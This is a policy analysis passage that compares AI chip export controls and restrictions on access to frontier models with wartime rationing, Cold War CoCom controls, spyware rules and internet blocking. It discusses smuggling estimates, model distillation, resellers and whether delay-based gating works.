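Writers on AI policy do not seem to have compared AI controls with wartime coupons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest. It proposes a limit on how many advanced chips the world's factories may make, modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly quotas for makers of controlled drugs and on OPEC's limits on oil output. Wartime coupons instead limited how much each buyer could have. The comparison in the table is therefore this report's own, based on the wartime records and the recent cases, and nobody else has tested it.

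| Feature | Rationed goods | AI chips | Access to gated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suppliers | Few refiners for petrol, millions of farms for food | A handful of designers, with Nvidia far ahead | One company per model, but a growing number of substitutes |
| Does use consume the good? | Yes | No, a chip works for years | It consumes computing time but not the model |
| Can buyers copy it? | No, but forgers can copy the coupons | No | Partly, by training another model on its answers |
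| Does the supplier see its use? | No | Rarely | It sees the requests but not always the person |
| Can the supplier withdraw access? | Only to future supplies | Not after delivery | Yes, within moments |
| Whose law governs the buyer? | The rationing government's | Usually China's | Often China's, but it could be any country's |
| Do buyers accept the rule's purpose? | Many did | Buyers in China have little reason to | Few in China do, though a ban on help with weapons may have wider support |
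| How much leakage defeats the policy? | A large share of the supply | Enough to build large computing clusters, if the aim is to limit quantity | A single user, if the aim is to withhold a dangerous ability |

Restricted chips most resemble rationed goods in their scarcity and in the mark-up smugglers can charge. Resold access to Claude usually sells at a discount, so it does not fit the wartime pattern of prices.

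### Few makers, lasting chips and copied models

AI chips come from even fewer suppliers than petrol did. Meat probably leaked more than petrol because farmers and small slaughterers could sell it outside the controlled channel, and the chip trade has no real equivalent of these small producers. Huawei is the obvious alternative to Nvidia, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that it will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

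Restricted chips have leaked even though few companies make them. Epoch AI finds that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia. Nvidia controls the first sale, but the chips then pass through server makers, cloud companies and shippers, much as rationed petrol passed through thousands of filling stations.

Only Anthropic can supply Claude, but other companies can supply models that do much of the same work, and some of these are free to download. The OPA faced no such competition when it rationed petrol, because no foreign refiner was giving petrol away. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese models with downloadable weights handled less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024. In 2026 they had about 61 per cent of usage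 among the leading models there.

Chip leakage is worse than the same percentage of petrol leakage because chips last for years. Black-market petrol was gone once a driver had burned it, so dealers needed new supplies every week. If smugglers bring 100,000 chips into China each year and each chip works for five years, 500,000 will be in use after five years. If the smuggling then stopped, China would still have all 500,000 the next day, and the last of them would run for another five years. A prosecution that starts two years after a shipment may deter other smugglers, but it does not remove the chips already delivered.

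Old chips lose importance as new ones appear. If the world's computing capacity doubled in a year, a fixed stock of smuggled chips would fall from 3 per cent of the total to 1.5 per cent, even if none were seized. Chip controls can therefore recover from an early leak, provided that the flow of smuggled chips does not grow as fast as the world's capacity.

Copying an AI model has no close parallel in wartime rationing. A forged coupon changed who got petrol but did not create more of it, and a smuggled chip likewise leaves one fewer for buyers elsewhere. Distillation, by contrast, leaves Claude intact and produces a second model, which its owner can copy without limit. Closing the accounts used for distillation does not remove what the new model has learned. A thief who stole the weights would have a perfect copy of the original model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the withdrawn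 AI Diffusion Rule was the first to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, and that the law behind the rule is still in force.

### What the supplier can see and take back

Chip makers usually don't know what happens to their chips after a sale, just as a grocer did not know what his customers did with their sugar. The OPA had the same problem with petrol, and needed inspectors outside concert halls to find out who was driving for pleasure. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, observes that export controls govern sales and do not verify where chips end up. In the Californian cases it describes, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Tang and Tran consider even the conditions on licensed H200 sales hard to audit once the chips are in China. Petrol rationing provided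 a better check on sellers, because a filling station that sold without coupons was short of coupons at its next delivery.

AI companies can see much more. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across many accounts and conversations. Qian reports that Clio once found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which Anthropic then banned. But transfer stations make such patterns harder to find by mixing many customers' requests.

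This visibility helps enforce rules about what people do more than rules about who they are. Anthropic's newer safeguard on Fable 5 blocks dangerous requests from anyone, so it applies whether or not a reseller is involved. To enforce the ban on customers in China, Anthropic has to know who is behind the account, and the reseller hides that.

The OPA could suspend a dealer or cancel an issue of coupons, but it could not recover petrol from a driver's tank. A model provider, by contrast, can cut off an account in the middle of a job. The effect may be brief, since resellers' suppliers can set up a replacement within hours, according to Qian.

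A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it could not sort its users by nationality. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that this led foreign governments and businesses to see dependence on American AI as a risk. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model a day later. Such models take much longer than a day or two to train, so the order could have affected only the timing and advertising of these releases, though Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence. Their broader point is still reasonable, because customers who have lost a service once are likely to want a backup.

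### Buyers beyond the reach of American law

Wartime officials and the people they regulated lived under the same law. The OPA rarely punished shoppers, but it could take away a driver's coupons. Governments could also reduce people's need for the black market. Britain, for example, ended the illegal trade in sweets by making sure the shops had enough.

American officials have no such powers in China. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, calls this "a gap in jurisdiction". The United States can block a sale, freeze assets or prosecute a smuggler, but no American law governs what a Chinese city pays companies to do. In one development zone in Beijing, the authorities refund 40 per cent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 per cent if it uses others.

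Sun argues that chip controls strengthen this system. When foreign chips are scarce, companies depend more on subsidised Chinese ones, which gives them more reason to serve the government's priorities. They also gain capability however they can, including by distilling American models, and this leads Washington to tighten the controls again. Sun accepts that this cycle would end if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models. The subsidies also help Washington in one way, because a company that gets a larger refund for using Chinese chips has less reason to pay a smuggler's mark-up for Nvidia's.

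Buyers' attitudes differ as much as their legal position. Many American drivers accepted that tyres were scarce and that everyone should share the burden, and Chester Bowles thought most people would obey as long as others did. A student in Shanghai has no comparable reason to respect a rule that exists to keep advanced AI from Chinese companies. The student's friends are unlikely to disapprove, and Qian finds that the Chinese government is not especially motivated to stop the trade. Conscience therefore has almost no weight in the grocer's calculation, which leaves only price and risk.

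Occupied France is a closer match for these attitudes than wartime Britain, because evading controls that served a foreign power could seem patriotic there. But the Germans were in France and could punish evaders. The United States can punish only intermediaries within its own reach or that of a cooperating government. Some intermediaries also accept the rules. Supermicro's compliance staff held up suspicious orders, and someone reported the chips in the New Jersey warehouse. The comparison with rationing is therefore stronger for the people who handle chips on the way to China than for the customers who receive them.

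### How much leakage is too much?

Petrol rationing saved tyres even though perhaps one gallon in twenty was diverted. Chip controls leak much more, and whether they can still work depends on their purpose. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing capacity, or 2.5 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, including rented and smuggled chips.

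Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. If those chips had gone to buyers elsewhere, China would have about 1.8 million and the rest of the world about 18.2 million, a ratio of about one to ten. On these rough figures, which come from two different sets of estimates, smuggling has cut the rest of the world's lead by nearly a third. Most of the lead remains, so a government that wanted to slow China down could call the restrictions a partial success.

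A government that wanted to stop any Chinese company from competing with the leading American ones might consider this much smuggling a failure. Epoch AI notes that 660,000 H100-equivalents is about what xAI, one of those American companies, had at the time. The smuggled chips would be much more useful together in a few data centres than scattered among hundreds of universities and small firms. Whether the smuggling is tolerable therefore depends on who gets the chips as well as how many are smuggled.

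People who accept similar estimates of smuggling can disagree about whether the controls work. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. But Washington has not settled what the controls are for, and until it does, there is no agreed threshold for how much leakage is too much.

Some critics think the controls would achieve less than hoped even without smuggling. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but points out that DeepSeek still built a highly competitive model by using memory better and training on synthetic data. Petrol rationing would have the same weakness if the government wanted to limit how far people drove, because drivers could keep finding ways to get more miles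 from each gallon. The chip controls still matter, because American companies can use the same methods with far more chips.

Gates on models are harder to judge by averages. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes policies that try to limit who reaches the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems of the day, from policies that try to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, away from everyone dangerous. The frontier gets more expensive every year, so controls on large numbers of chips have some chance of limiting who can reach it. But the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls over time. If matching a certain model costs $100 million today and the cost falls by three-quarters a year, it will be about $1.6 million in three years. Toner compares this to a world in which atomic bombs need less and less uranium, until the authorities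 have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that withholding models gains a few months at most. They would rather put the effort into making hospitals, power grids and laboratories harder to attack. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that gating models could draw money away from such work while concentrating power in a few companies and agencies.

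Delaying attackers by a few months can still be worthwhile, and Nolan (2026) reported that this was the purpose Anthropic gave for restricting Mythos. Suppose that the makers of a hospital's software need five months to repair the flaws that a new model can find. If attackers get a comparable model after eight months, the repairs will have been finished for three months, so the restriction will have served its purpose even though it didn't last. If they get one after two months, the hospital will be exposed for three months.

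*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates that downloadable models usually lag the best models by about eight months, while Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* estimates 6 to 18 months. Interconnects also expects the best downloadable models to fall further behind. Just Security is less hopeful because Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly by distillation.

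Toner also supports short delays, though she opposes trying to withhold abilities indefinitely. She calls the delay an "adaptation buffer" that governments should use to prepare. Ee and Kraprayoon compare it to a lockdown, which helps only if people get vaccinated before it ends. In their view, China's zero-Covid policy gave the country two years, but too few old people had effective vaccines when it ended, and a wave of deaths followed. Many hospitals and water utilities could also fail to benefit from a delay because they lack the staff to use new tools. Delay also keeps a useful model from honest customers.

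A gate that keeps out most criminals but not all works better against some dangers than others. Suppose 1,000 criminals would each use a model to attack one hospital a month. A gate that keeps out 950 of them leaves 50 attacks a month, which the police and the hospitals' technicians might manage. But if each of the 1,000 wants to release a virus that spreads around the world, even one who gets through is too many. Delaying them also helps less, unless the delay is long enough to prepare vaccines or stricter checks on laboratory materials. The claim that one leak defeats the policy is therefore right about some weapons but too strong for most cybercrime.

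Higher costs can protect people too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concedes that a smuggler could evade any single check, but argues that the costs of evasion compound when regulators combine several. If three independent checks each stop 30 per cent of shipments, only about 34 per cent get past all three. But checks are not always independent. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the same few people handled the leases, the audit and the inspection. Extra cost also discourages a student or a small broker more than a terrorist who needs the model only once.

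### Cold War controls, spyware and internet blocking

The Cold War is a better precedent than rationing for a contest with a rival state. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies, eventually 17 countries, kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through an informal committee called CoCom. The KGB responded with bribes, dummy companies and about a thousand agents. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) cites a US Defense Department calculation that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Such figures are uncertain, since in 1978 the official who ran the department's export controls estimated the lead in electronics at only two to five years. Even so, the length of the lead is a more natural measure for chip controls than the share of goods diverted, which suits rationed petrol.

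CoCom also relied on several governments to enforce one rule. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States controlled re-exports, so goods could leak through its allies. Toshiba's machine-tool company refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. Like Bowles's drivers, it did not want to be the only honest one. The machines it sold helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

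Galeev and Sastry think CoCom essentially worked, while Lind and Mastanduno give more of the credit to the Soviet economy. A Soviet truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee could all compete for the same IBM computer. Managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and how many turns to make. Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at using what they obtain, so the same amount of leakage would probably help China more. Lewis writes in *H200* that earlier American attempts to keep China two generations behind in computer chips failed, partly because older chips could do many of the same military jobs.

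CoCom is less useful for understanding prices or small traders, because its main opponent was a state that would pay for a single machine and send spies to get it. Rationing is a better guide to a market with dozens of sellers, where legal supply and the risk of arrest affect what a broker can earn.

Spyware is a better precedent than rationing for companies that change their names and addresses, because a company can create another company in days, whereas a wartime driver had one name and one car. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary successor to CoCom. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes how sellers responded by moving to countries with weaker rules. For example, the Israeli company QuaDream reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel.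 The Atlantic Council sees the same pattern in a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

The Atlantic Council therefore wants regulators to track owners, resellers and key staff across the whole market, instead of listing companies one by one. This approach fits front companies and large resellers well, but the comparison with spyware companies is weaker for model makers. A spyware company moves abroad to make forbidden sales, whereas Anthropic is trying to prevent them, even if it earns money when it fails.

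Internet blocking is the closest precedent for the ordinary user of a transfer station. China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, and Qian points out that it created a thriving trade in VPNs, services that route a user's traffic through another country. Barriers to Claude have likewise created work for people who can get around them. Blocking explains better than rationing why the service can be cheap, since one server abroad can carry thousands of people's traffic. Even a barrier that can be bypassed can influence a population, because many people will not take the trouble to get around it. That is enough for a censor who cares what most people read, but not for a provider worried about one determined user.

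Once a model's weights are public, encryption is a better precedent than rationing. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts. Court rulings and government decisions eventually relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This precedent fits Claude poorly, because Anthropic keeps the weights on computers it controls and can still refuse requests.
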